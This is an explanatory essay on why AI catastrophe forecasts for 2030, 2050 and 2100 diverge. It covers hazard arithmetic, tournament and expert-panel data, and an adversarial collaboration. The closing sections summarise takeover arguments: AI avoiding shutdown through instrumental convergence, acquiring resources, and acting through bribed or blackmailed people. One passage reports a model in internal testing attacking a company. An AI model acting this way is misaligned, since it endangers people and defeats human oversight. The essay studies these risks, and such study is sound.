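# Why AI forecasters who agree on long-term catastrophe risk disagree about the next few years

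## What a catastrophe forecast with a date says

An AI catastrophe forecast estimates the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a disaster of a given size by a given date. The disaster can range from killing a tenth of humanity to killing everyone, and the date can be four years or a century away. AI researchers and generalist forecasters have made such estimates for years, and AI systems now make them too. People who roughly agree on the probability of catastrophe by the end of this century can differ by a factor of ten or more on the probability by 2030. This is partly because they disagree about when dangerous systems will exist, how fast those systems will do harm, and what might hold them back. The gap also comes from how the questions are posed and from readers who mistake one date for another.

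One such forecast became international news in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them), replied that Coxon was correct about AI killing all humans and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) carried both posts and one from Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks, who thought extinction could come "in the next few years" but gave no figure.

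So Coxon had given a date, 2030, without a probability, while Hubinger had given a probability of more than 10% over ten years. Within two days, the two claims had been combined. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed the combined claim to Coxon in the headline, although the article quotes Hubinger accurately. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, also quoted Hubinger accurately but then restated his claim as a greater than 10% chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030". The summary line of an Irish Times opinion column, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), puts humanity's odds of still existing by 2030 at almost 90 per cent. That line also treats "more than 10%" as "slightly more than 10%". Hubinger had given only a lower bound, so a private estimate of 40% would fit his words just as well. Forlini (2026),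 in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, kept the claims separate, attributing the 2030 date to Coxon, who gave no odds, and presenting the 10% as a ten-year estimate.

A 10% risk of catastrophe in the ten years from September 2026 implies very little about the risk by the end of 2030, a little over four years into that period. The risk by 2030 can't be higher than 10%, but it could be anything up to that. A forecaster who spreads the risk evenly over the ten years would put it at about 4.4% by the end of 2030. One who thinks the yearly risk doubles every year would put it at about 0.2%, and one who expects nearly all of the danger in 2028 and 2029 would put it close to 10%.

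Hubinger's other remarks narrow this down only a bit. He also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", as the British radio station Gaydio reported, and that his worry was superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arising from systems that build smarter versions of themselves. If the risk is low now and higher later, less than an even share of it falls before 2031. But he added that the process "is happening faster than we thought", which moves some of the risk earlier. His figure for 2030 could be above or below 4.4%, given what he posted.

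### Doom, extinction and catastrophe

Numbers like Hubinger's are called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". A p(doom) is a person's probability that AI will cause some disaster, often with no date and no definition of the disaster. Shendruk uses the term to mean human extinction. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) found that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The estimates Scribner collected have no deadlines, and they range from 10%, the low end of two people's ranges, to 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

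A missing deadline can make two quite different forecasts look alike. Scribner lists the estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, as 10–20%, with no deadline. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) gives the same range for Hinton, but over the next three decades. Spread evenly over thirty years, that is between 3.5% and 7% in the first ten, below Hubinger's "more than 10%". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) describes a 10% figure from a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers as close to Hubinger's, without giving a deadline for the survey's figure.

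The outcome must be defined as carefully as the date. Unless a study defines it otherwise, an AI catastrophe is an event caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. Extinction means that everyone dies. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. An engineered pandemic that killed one person in six and then ended would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if societies rebuilt afterwards. A slow, permanent collapse could be existential without killing enough people in any five-year period to count as a catastrophe. Rapid extinction would also be a catastrophe, so a forecaster must give catastrophe at least as high a probability as rapid extinction over the same period. The same forecaster could still give catastrophe a 10% chance and extinction almost none.

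Forecasts that humanity will lose control of AI are easily confused with forecasts of extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in the same week, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline mentions extinction, but the quoted forecast is about loss of control and gives no year. Christiano distinguished the two steps elsewhere. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he expects humanity to lose control permanently if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and he wrote that in that event "most people could die". This forecast is conditional, meaning that it applies only if developers build such a system. To turn it into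 a dated probability of extinction, a reader would have to add the probability that someone builds the system, the year, and a probability in place of "could".

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his long studies of expert prediction, proposed remedying this kind of vagueness by tying the forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). Harford points out that waiting is a poor test when the event is the death of all humans. The measure and the deadline are still useful, because without them nobody can compare one person's forecast with another's. A project involving Tetlock now gives AI systems' forecasts of the same catastrophe for more than one date, and Harford reports probabilities of under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

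Shendruk has a more basic complaint, that p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign" and that no data support it. Hinton more or less agrees; he told CNN, in an interview Scribner cites, that anyone giving such probabilities is making a wild guess. Axios observed that inside an AI company a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. These are fair warnings against reading the figures as measurements. Arithmetic can't make a poor guess good, but it can show that two guesses by one person are inconsistent, or that two people who seem to agree expect very different futures.

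### Cumulative risk and hazard

A probability with a deadline is a cumulative risk, the probability that an event has happened by a given date. It never falls as the date moves later. The hazard rate is the probability per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. This concept is standard in engineering. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560*, a technical letter on reliability, defines it as the chance that a component fails in the next unit of time given that it has survived so far, and notes that this chance can increase, decrease or remain constant.

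Survival connects the two quantities. If the hazard in the first year is h₁, the chance of getting through that year without the event is exp(−h₁). The chance of getting through the second year as well is exp(−h₁) × exp(−h₂), which equals exp(−(h₁ + h₂)), and each further year adds its own hazard to the sum. Whatever is not survival is the cumulative risk:

P(by t) = 1 − exp(−sum of yearly hazards up to t)

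IEEE's *Hazard Function* gives the same relation in continuous form, with an integral in place of the sum. For small hazards the result is close to plain addition. Ten years at 1% a year give 9.5%, a little short of 10%, because the later years only matter if the earlier ones have passed safely. (Strictly, the hazard is a continuous rate, so a hazard of 1% a year means a chance of 0.995% over that year. At the levels in most AI forecasts the difference is negligible.)

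Three hypothetical forecasters all put the risk of AI catastrophe at 10% from January 2027 through the end of 2100, a span of 74 years. Each forecaster's yearly hazards must therefore add up to −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The forecasters differ only in how they spread that total across the years.

The steady forecaster thinks every year is equally dangerous, so the hazard is 0.105 divided by 74, or 0.14% a year. With a constant hazard λ, the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−λt). Over four years, this gives a 0.57% chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2030.

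The late forecaster thinks the hazard grows by 5% a year. To give the same total, it has to start at about 0.015% in 2027, and it doesn't reach 0.5% until 2100. The risk over the first four years is about 0.06%.

The early forecaster places half of the total risk before 2031, so the risk by the end of 2030 is 5%. This implies a hazard of about 1.3% a year for four years. If the other half is spread evenly over the following seventy years, the hazard drops to less than 0.08% a year, a seventeenth of the earlier rate.

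| Forecaster | By end of 2030 | By end of 2050 | By end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: constant hazard | 0.57% | 3.4% | 10% |
| Late: hazard grows 5% a year | 0.06% | 0.65% | 10% |
| Early: half the total before 2031 | 5% | 6.5% | 10% |

A survey that asked these three forecasters only about 2100 would show perfect agreement. But the early forecaster's estimate of the risk by 2030 is about eighty times the late forecaster's, and by 2050 it is still ten times as high. If no catastrophe has happened by the start of 2031, the early forecaster should lower their estimate of the risk for the rest of the century to 5.3%, since half of the danger they expected has passed. The steady forecaster should lower theirs only to 9.5%, and the late forecaster to 9.9%.

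These curves are all hard to believe as they stand. A constant hazard makes 2027 as dangerous as 2090, which is odd for a technology that changes every few months, and a growth rate of 5% a year is a number picked for convenience. The curves also don't show why a forecaster expects catastrophe early or late. The late forecaster might think that dangerous AI is decades away, or that it will exist by 2029 but governments will keep it contained until the 2080s, and both beliefs could produce much the same percentages.

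### A model with causes in it

One way to put the reasons back is to build the cumulative risk out of the events that would have to happen:

P(C ≤ t) = Σ P(A = a) · q(a) · P(L + G ≤ t − a)

C is the year of the catastrophe and t is the deadline. A is the year in which someone first builds dangerous AI, meaning AI that can cause a catastrophe itself or enable people to cause one. The sum runs over every year a up to the deadline. For each year, the first factor is the probability that dangerous AI arrives then. The second, q(a), is the probability that dangerous AI first built in that year ever leads to catastrophe, however long it takes. The last factor is the probability that the catastrophe, if it happens at all, happens by the deadline. L is the delay between the first dangerous system and the point at which enough people have died to meet the definition of a catastrophe. G is any further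 delay that restrictions impose, such as a safety test that a system must pass before release or a government order to stop training. A restriction that permanently prevents the catastrophe lowers q(a) instead of adding to G.

When the deadline is distant, the last factor is close to 1 unless a forecaster expects the two delays to last for generations. If dangerous AI arrives in 2035 and the deadline is 2100, for example, the delays have sixty-five years to run their course. The forecast is then roughly the chance that dangerous AI arrives before the deadline, multiplied by an average of q. For someone who is nearly sure that it will arrive within a few decades, the forecast for 2100 is roughly q. Forecasters can still disagree about both numbers and reach the same total. Someone who gives even odds that dangerous AI arrives this century and sets q at 20% forecasts 10%, as does someone who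 is certain it will arrive and sets q at 10%.

A forecast with a near deadline depends on when dangerous AI arrives and how soon harm follows, as well as on q. For a forecast from 2027 to the end of 2030, only four arrival years count, and the delay can be three years at most. Suppose two forecasters both set q at 10% and both feel sure that dangerous AI will come early enough for any harm to occur by 2100, so each gives 10% for the century. To keep the calculation short, suppose also that if dangerous AI comes before 2031, it comes in 2028. One forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival in 2028 and a 50% chance that any harm would follow within two years. That makes 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 3% by the end of 2030. The other gives 10% for each, which makes 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Their forecasts for 2030 differ by a factor of thirty, even though they agree on how dangerous the technology is in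 the end, because their estimates differ by a factor of six for arrival and five for delay.

The September statements each cover only some of these quantities. Hubinger's remark that present models pose little risk implies that A is still ahead, and "faster than we thought" moves it closer. His admission that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" bears on q. He set t at ten years. The posts quoted in the press contain nothing about L or G, which are among the quantities needed to convert his figure into one for 2030. Christiano's conditional warning is almost entirely about q and gives no dates.

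Takeoff speed, which is how fast AI capabilities rise after they reach roughly human level, is not a separate variable in the formula. A fast takeoff shortens L. It may also raise q, since people would have less time to notice and correct problems.

The model's most obvious simplification is that dangerous AI arrives only once. Scribner describes two broad routes to disaster, in which people either use powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. An AI good enough to help design a pathogen may come years before one that could escape all human control, so a fuller model would give each route its own A, q, L and G. A world that survives the first generation of dangerous systems also faces later, perhaps more capable ones, but the formula uses a single q for the whole sequence.

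The formula also treats q and the delays as independent, though a delay might well change q. A two-year pause gives researchers more time to work on alignment but also gives less careful developers time to catch up, so the direction of the effect is debatable. Harm can also begin inside the laboratory, where a rule about release does nothing to slow it, but adding L to G assumes that harm starts only after release is permitted. Nolan describes a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face by a model that was still in internal testing. The formula also omits other disasters, such as a nuclear war in 2040, that could end AI development. Finally, the letters stand for a forecaster's beliefs, which questionnaire answers do not always match, since the wording of a question can change the answer.

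## What forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 show

Most published estimates of AI risk have one deadline or none, so they don't show how a forecaster spreads the risk over time. Three exercises each asked their forecasters about 2030, 2050 and 2100: a tournament in 2022, a survey of experts in the spring of 2026, and a panel of AI models that has produced new forecasts every week since September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which includes Tetlock, ran all three. In each exercise, forecasters place only a small share of the century's risk before 2031, but that share varies a lot between groups.

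### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, and its forecasters made their last updates a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with an accurate record on short-range questions, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. (The summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute swaps those two numbers, but it also counts 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI.)

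Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in teams that mixed the two, and finally reviewed another team's work. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the tournament's forecasts of biological disasters, describes a debate that covered 59 questions and typically took each person dozens of hours.

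AI extinction, in the tournament, meant that AI wipes out humanity or cuts the population below 5,000. AI catastrophe had the definition given earlier. The median forecasts were:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
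| Catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The AI experts gave higher figures than the superforecasters every time, but the ratio between the two was smaller for later dates. For extinction, the experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. If the groups had disagreed only about the total risk from AI, and not about how it is spread over the years, the ratio would have been about the same at every date. The gap in percentage points, however, grows from 0.02 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100. That gap may matter more to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, but the ratios are a better guide to what people believe about timing.

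According to Hadshar, the teams argued mainly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way of killing so many people. In the model given earlier, these are disagreements about A, the arrival date, and q, the chance that dangerous AI ever leads to catastrophe.

Nobody will be able to check a forecast for 2100 for many decades, so the tournament's organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best scored highest. Forecasts for 2030 and 2100 therefore came with different incentives, which is one reason to be careful about dividing one by the other.

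Hadshar gives separate medians for the top fifth of scorers in each group. The top AI experts and the top superforecasters nearly agreed on the risk of catastrophe by 2050, at 0.5% and 0.46%, and were fairly close for 2100, at 3% and 1.82%. But for 2030 the experts' median was 0.03%, 30 times the superforecasters' 0.001%. Prominent forecasters also agree about the long term and disagree about the short term, though the medians here come from only five experts and 16 superforecasters.

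The institute also surveyed members of the public for comparison. Their median forecasts for extinction were 0.001% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. These were close to the AI experts' medians for 2050 and 2100, but a twentieth of the experts' median for 2030. The public's answers to such questions vary greatly with the format, so this comparison is weaker than the sample might suggest.

### The forecasts made in 2026

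AI has changed a lot in the four years since the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent human forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The panel's ninth round ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked about AI catastrophe using the tournament's threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity within five years. It also asked what would happen if AI progress turned out slow or rapid. Without either condition, the median expert gave catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

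The panel's 0.3% for 2030 is almost the same as the 0.35% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022, but its figure for 2100 is less than half of their 12%. The panel and the tournament recruited different people, so the lower figure for 2100 doesn't show that experts have become less worried about the long run. The 2030 forecasts also cover periods of different lengths, about eight years for the tournament and four and a half for the panel, so the panel's average yearly risk is about one and a half times as high.

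A median also leaves out much of the variation in forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's earlier forecasts, across all questions, to disagreement between experts and about half to the uncertainty each expert expresses about their own answer. It does not report this split for catastrophe by 2030 alone, and there is no reason to assume an even split for such a rare event.

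The AI models' forecasts appear on a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced on September 11. The institute ranks models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and uses the four highest-scoring eligible models, with no more than one per model family. At launch, these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short rationale and a list of its main sources. The headline figure is the median of the four models' forecasts.

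On September 10, 2026, the median forecasts for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the population, with AI as the proximate cause, were 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Harford's figure of under 5% by 2050 is lower, perhaps because the forecasts change from week to week. The proximate-cause requirement might exclude a war that AI had made more likely but that people fought with ordinary nuclear weapons.

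The panel is small, and its four models are closely related. Two come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all four can read the same web pages, including the results of the tournament and of LEAP. Their forecasts for 2050 still differed by a factor of five, from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Their combined medians are close to those of the AI experts in 2022, who gave 0.35%, 5% and 12%. The models may have reached similar conclusions on their own or absorbed the earlier answers, and the medians are consistent with both explanations.

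The models' forecasts were 1.6 times as high as the LEAP experts' for 2030, three times as high for 2050 and about two and a half times as high for 2100. These two panels were closest to agreeing on 2030, the reverse of the pattern between experts and superforecasters in 2022, so disagreement about AI risk is not always larger for nearer dates.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) leads with the finding that more than half of the AI researchers questioned want to slow or stop frontier AI development. This policy preference can't be compared with forecasts for specific years, because researchers with very different forecasts can share it. One researcher might want to stop because of a 1% risk by 2030 and another because of a 30% risk by 2100.

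### How much of the risk falls before 2031

Dividing a group's median for 2030 by its median for 2100 shows roughly how much of the century's risk the group expects by the end of 2030. The last column of the table below gives the share that would fall in that period if the hazard were constant from the day of the forecast, as it was for the steady forecaster described earlier. This share is larger for the 2022 tournament because its forecasts were made longer before 2030.

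| Forecasters and outcome | By 2030 | By 2100 | Share before 2031 | Share with a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 superforecasters, extinction | 0.0001% | 0.38% | 0.03% | 10–11% |
| 2022 AI experts, extinction | 0.02% | 3% | 0.7% | 10–11% |
| 2022 superforecasters, catastrophe | 0.01% | 2.13% | 0.5% | 10–11% |
| 2022 AI experts, catastrophe | 0.35% | 12% | 2.9% | 10–11% |
| 2026 LEAP experts, catastrophe | 0.3% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
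| 2026 AI models, catastrophe | 0.47% | 12.3% | 3.8% | 6% |

In 2022 both groups expected the risk to come late. The share of catastrophe risk by 2100 that superforecasters placed before 2030 was about a twentieth of what it would be if the yearly risk were constant. The AI experts' share was about a quarter of that level. For extinction, both shares were even lower. Some teams pointed to the logistics of killing everyone, including millions of people in very remote places. Such obstacles could make extinction by 2030 seem much less plausible than by 2100.

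The superforecasters' tiny early share for AI seems to reflect something they believed about AI, most obviously that the dangerous kind did not exist yet, and not simply poor judgment about near dates. Hadshar also gives their medians for other dangers, where the early shares were larger. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 0.5% by 2030 and 4% by 2100, which places 12.5% of the total risk before 2030. The share was about 9% for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where the hazard should be close to constant, and about 5% for a natural catastrophe.

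The 2026 experts' medians fit a nearly constant hazard, averaging about 0.07% a year up to the end of 2030, 0.09% a year from 2031 to 2050, and 0.06% a year after that. The AI models' medians imply a hazard that rises and falls more, averaging about 0.11%, 0.29% and 0.14% a year over the same periods. The models' figure of 0.01% for the first twelve months makes the early rise steeper. It leaves 0.46% for the remaining three years and four months to the end of 2030, or around 0.14% a year. That is roughly fourteen times the first year's rate, but the ratio is imprecise because 0.01% is so small and heavily rounded.

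None of these groups resembles the early forecaster in the hypothetical example, who placed half of the century's risk before 2031. Their forecasts are also far below the warnings of September 2026. If the risk in Hubinger's "more than 10%" over ten years were spread evenly, it would come to at least 4.4% by the end of 2030, more than nine times the AI models' 0.47%. His figure was also for extinction, which is a much stricter outcome than catastrophe.

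The shares in the table have a flaw that is easy to miss, which is that they may describe nobody. The median answer for 2030 and the median answer for 2100 can come from different people. Suppose that a panel has three members:

| Panel member | By 2030 | By 2100 | Own share before 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.001% | 5% | 0.02% |
| Ben | 0.3% | 0.5% | 60% |
| Chloe | 4% | 20% | 20% |

The medians are 0.3% and 5%, the same as those of the LEAP experts, and dividing them gives 6%. But no member of this panel has a share near 6%, and the median share is 20%. Another panel could have the same two medians and a median share of 1%, for example if its members answered 0.3% and 30%, 0.005% and 5%, and 0.4% and 4%. The yearly hazards above have the same weakness because they also come from medians.

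Calculating each person's share first and then taking the median avoids this problem. The institute has done this for AI's share of total catastrophe risk. It divided each LEAP respondent's forecast of AI catastrophe by the same person's forecast of catastrophe from any cause, and found that the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total to AI, assuming rapid progress. It has not published the equivalent calculation for the share of AI risk that falls before 2031.

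### The spread within each group

The institute released the individual answers from the 2022 tournament, and they vary much more within groups than between them. In the tournament's first stage, one superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030 at 21.9%, while at least one other put it at exactly zero. The superforecasters' final median was one in a million.

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* measures this spread for 2100, using 163 pooled answers from experts and superforecasters. It converts each answer into a constant yearly risk and leaves out seven answers of exactly zero, six of which came from superforecasters. The yearly risk at the 95th percentile was about 489,000 times the risk at the 5th. Over the century, the total risk is about one in a million at the 5th percentile and about 37% at the 95th. Because the method assumes each person's yearly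 risk never changes, it can't show when anyone expected the danger to come.

Another reanalysis of the same data compared how widely the answers spread for each date, using a base-ten logarithmic scale on which each unit is a factor of ten. Among superforecasters, the middle half of the answers generally covered a wider range for 2030 than for 2100, most clearly for AI. The AI experts' answers also spread more widely for 2030. Leaving aside two outliers, their answers for extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a thousand to near certainty, or about three orders of magnitude, while their answers for 2030 covered roughly ten orders of magnitude.

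The 15 experts on existential risk in general were sharply divided about 2030, but their estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 all lay within one or two orders of magnitude of each other.

The exact widths are not fully reliable. Zero has no logarithm, so the reanalysis plotted answers of zero as one in a quadrillion. If a quarter of a group answered zero for 2030, the lower edge of the middle half would be that arbitrary number. Some of the spread at the bottom of the scale may also be noise, because few people can have a considered reason for choosing one in a billion over one in a hundred million.

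Even so, the wider spread for 2030 carries some information about timing. A person's 2030 probability is their 2100 probability multiplied by s, the share of the risk that they place before 2031. In logarithms the multiplication becomes a sum:

log P(2030) = log P(2100) + log s

If everyone had the same share s, each person's answer for 2030 would sit the same distance below their answer for 2100, and the two sets of answers would be equally spread out. A wider spread for 2030, unless it comes from noise or the treatment of zeros, means that people have different shares, so they disagree about the timing of the risk as well as its size.

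But a wider spread of forecasts for 2030 than for 2100 doesn't establish that people who agree about 2100 disagree about 2030. In a hypothetical tournament, everyone who gives 10% for 2100 might give 1% for 2030, everyone who gives 1% might give 0.01%, and everyone who gives 0.1% might give 0.0001%. The answers would then cover two orders of magnitude for 2100 and four for 2030, yet any two people who agreed about 2100 would also agree about 2030. The people most pessimistic about 2100 would also be the most pessimistic about 2030, leaving no separate disagreement about timing to explain.

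The 15 general experts are some evidence against that possibility. Their answers for 2100 were close together, so most of their disagreement about 2030 has to come from different values of s. They are the closest thing in the data to a group that agrees about the century, but the group is small and agrees only loosely, since a range of two orders of magnitude can include both 0.5% and 50%.

A proper test would compare the 2030 estimates of forecasters whose 2100 estimates fall in a narrow band, such as 5% to 15%. No one appears to have published this comparison. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It reports that the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not particularly extreme short-range ones. These forecasters also overestimated other people's long-range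 forecasts. Karger and colleagues think this is consistent with people looking for evidence that confirms their views, and doing so more freely when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome.

That finding seems to conflict with the reanalysis, since it places the unusual answers in the distant future. The two are compatible if extremeness is measured in percentage points. Someone who gives 50% for 2100 and 0.5% for 2030 is nearly 50 points above the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 and only half a point above it for 2030, although the ratio to the median is much larger for 2030. The tournament's short-range questions also covered many subjects besides catastrophe, and Karger and colleagues compared strong believers in AI risk with everyone else rather than comparing people who gave the same answer for 2100.

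The data for a matched comparison already exist, but the tournament had only about 30 AI experts, and only a handful of them would fall within a narrow band of long-term risk estimates. The 88 superforecasters would make a larger sample, but their risk estimates were much lower. LEAP would be a better source because its forecasts are recent and 2030 is now close enough that the near-term answers depend on AI systems people can examine.

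## Two groups that nearly agreed over a thousand years but not over this century

In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a study that nearly reversed that matched comparison. It chose two groups that disagreed sharply about the risk by 2100 and had them argue for eight weeks. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 stayed more than a hundredfold apart, but they gave similar odds that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years. Taken at face value, this suggests that even their disagreement about this century is mostly about timing.

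### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides of a question work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, came from the 2022 tournament, where each had put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each of them to give a probability above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the project, had recommended or approved the experts in this group.

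The participants debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century*, which argues the concerned side's case, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

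The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. At the end, the lowest forecast in the concerned group, 2.4%, was still above the highest among the sceptics, 2%.

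Much of even that small change came from the news. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than expected. The participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 that might narrow their disagreement, but one of the best would close only about 5% of the gap.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. When the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, the two groups' lists mostly matched. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the concerned group's first argument for its own side, that many things must go right for humanity to survive, was missing from the sceptics' list of that side's arguments.

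Such stalemates are common. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars said when asked whether such a project had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34% described some updating, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Many of those scholars could at least run a study together, but nobody in the AI project could run an experiment on the year 2100. The original report on the AI project had "potential and pitfalls" in its subtitle, which became "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration" in the journal version, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025).

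### Powerful AI by 2100, and then what?

Both groups thought AI would probably become very capable this century, so the sceptics' lower risk estimates did not simply reflect doubt about AI's capabilities. The sceptics' median probability that "powerful AI" would exist by 2100 was 90%, compared with 88% for the concerned group. Powerful AI was defined as AI that outperforms humans at the cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

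If an existential catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing each group's forecast of catastrophe by its probability that powerful AI arrives by 2100 gives the risk if it does arrive. This raises the concerned group's forecast from 20% to 23% and the sceptics' from 0.12% to 0.13%. The concerned group's forecast is about 170 times the sceptics' either way, so their different probabilities of arrival explain none of the gap.

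The date of arrival within the century could still matter, since powerful AI that arrived in 2090 would have only ten years to do any damage before the century ended. The groups probably disagreed about this date. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, while the median sceptic gave 2%, and every concerned participant's forecast was higher than every sceptic's.

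The groups were much further apart on when AI would take over from humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". This meant AI dominating people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other species in 2023. Some participants did not think such a handover would necessarily be bad. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never". So the typical sceptic expected powerful AI this century but thought humans would stay in charge for at least 350 years after that.

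Rosenberg and colleagues later called three sceptics to ask about this long interval, and reviewed the group's written reasons. Several sceptics thought the last few percent of tasks would take a long time to automate, as they had with self-driving cars. They expected physical skill to come later than cognitive skill, and thought an AI would need it to gain power over physical resources. Two doubted that training on more text would improve AI much, and said they would reconsider if it could learn from sensory data as people do. Powerful AI might also go unused because it cost too much or because societies decided against it. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

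In the model given earlier, A is the arrival of AI that can cause a catastrophe. The sceptics might not think that powerful AI, as defined here, can do that. They may expect A to come long after 2100, or the delay L to be very long. All these answers date from the weeks after GPT-4's release, and some of the sceptics may have changed their dates since.

### The reasons each side gave

Much of the written debate about 2100 was also about speed. The sceptics argued that new technology takes longer to build than its developers expect, and even longer to spread. James (all the names are aliases) said his view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because someone would first have to build the AI, it would then have to become misaligned, and killing everyone would take a long time after that. The concerned group thought that developers might only need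 to extend or combine existing methods, and that human-level AI would quickly speed up AI research. They also thought it wouldn't need robots, since it could work through computer systems or people, including people it had bribed or blackmailed.

Blake, another sceptic, asked why an AI that could live forever would hurry when it could sterilise humanity slowly instead. A moderator suggested that it might hurry because the expansion of the universe puts some resources out of reach every year, and because humans who had built one such AI might build a rival. Flint, also a sceptic, replied that an AI trying to secure cosmic resources should ignore Earth and leave quickly.

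That exchange assumes an AI that wants resources and would remove people who got in its way, and the groups disagreed about how likely such an AI was. The concerned group relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Stella argued that this could happen even if developers gave a system limited goals, and that someone would eventually build a system with unlimited ones. An AI might also learn a goal that looked safe in training but proved dangerous elsewhere.

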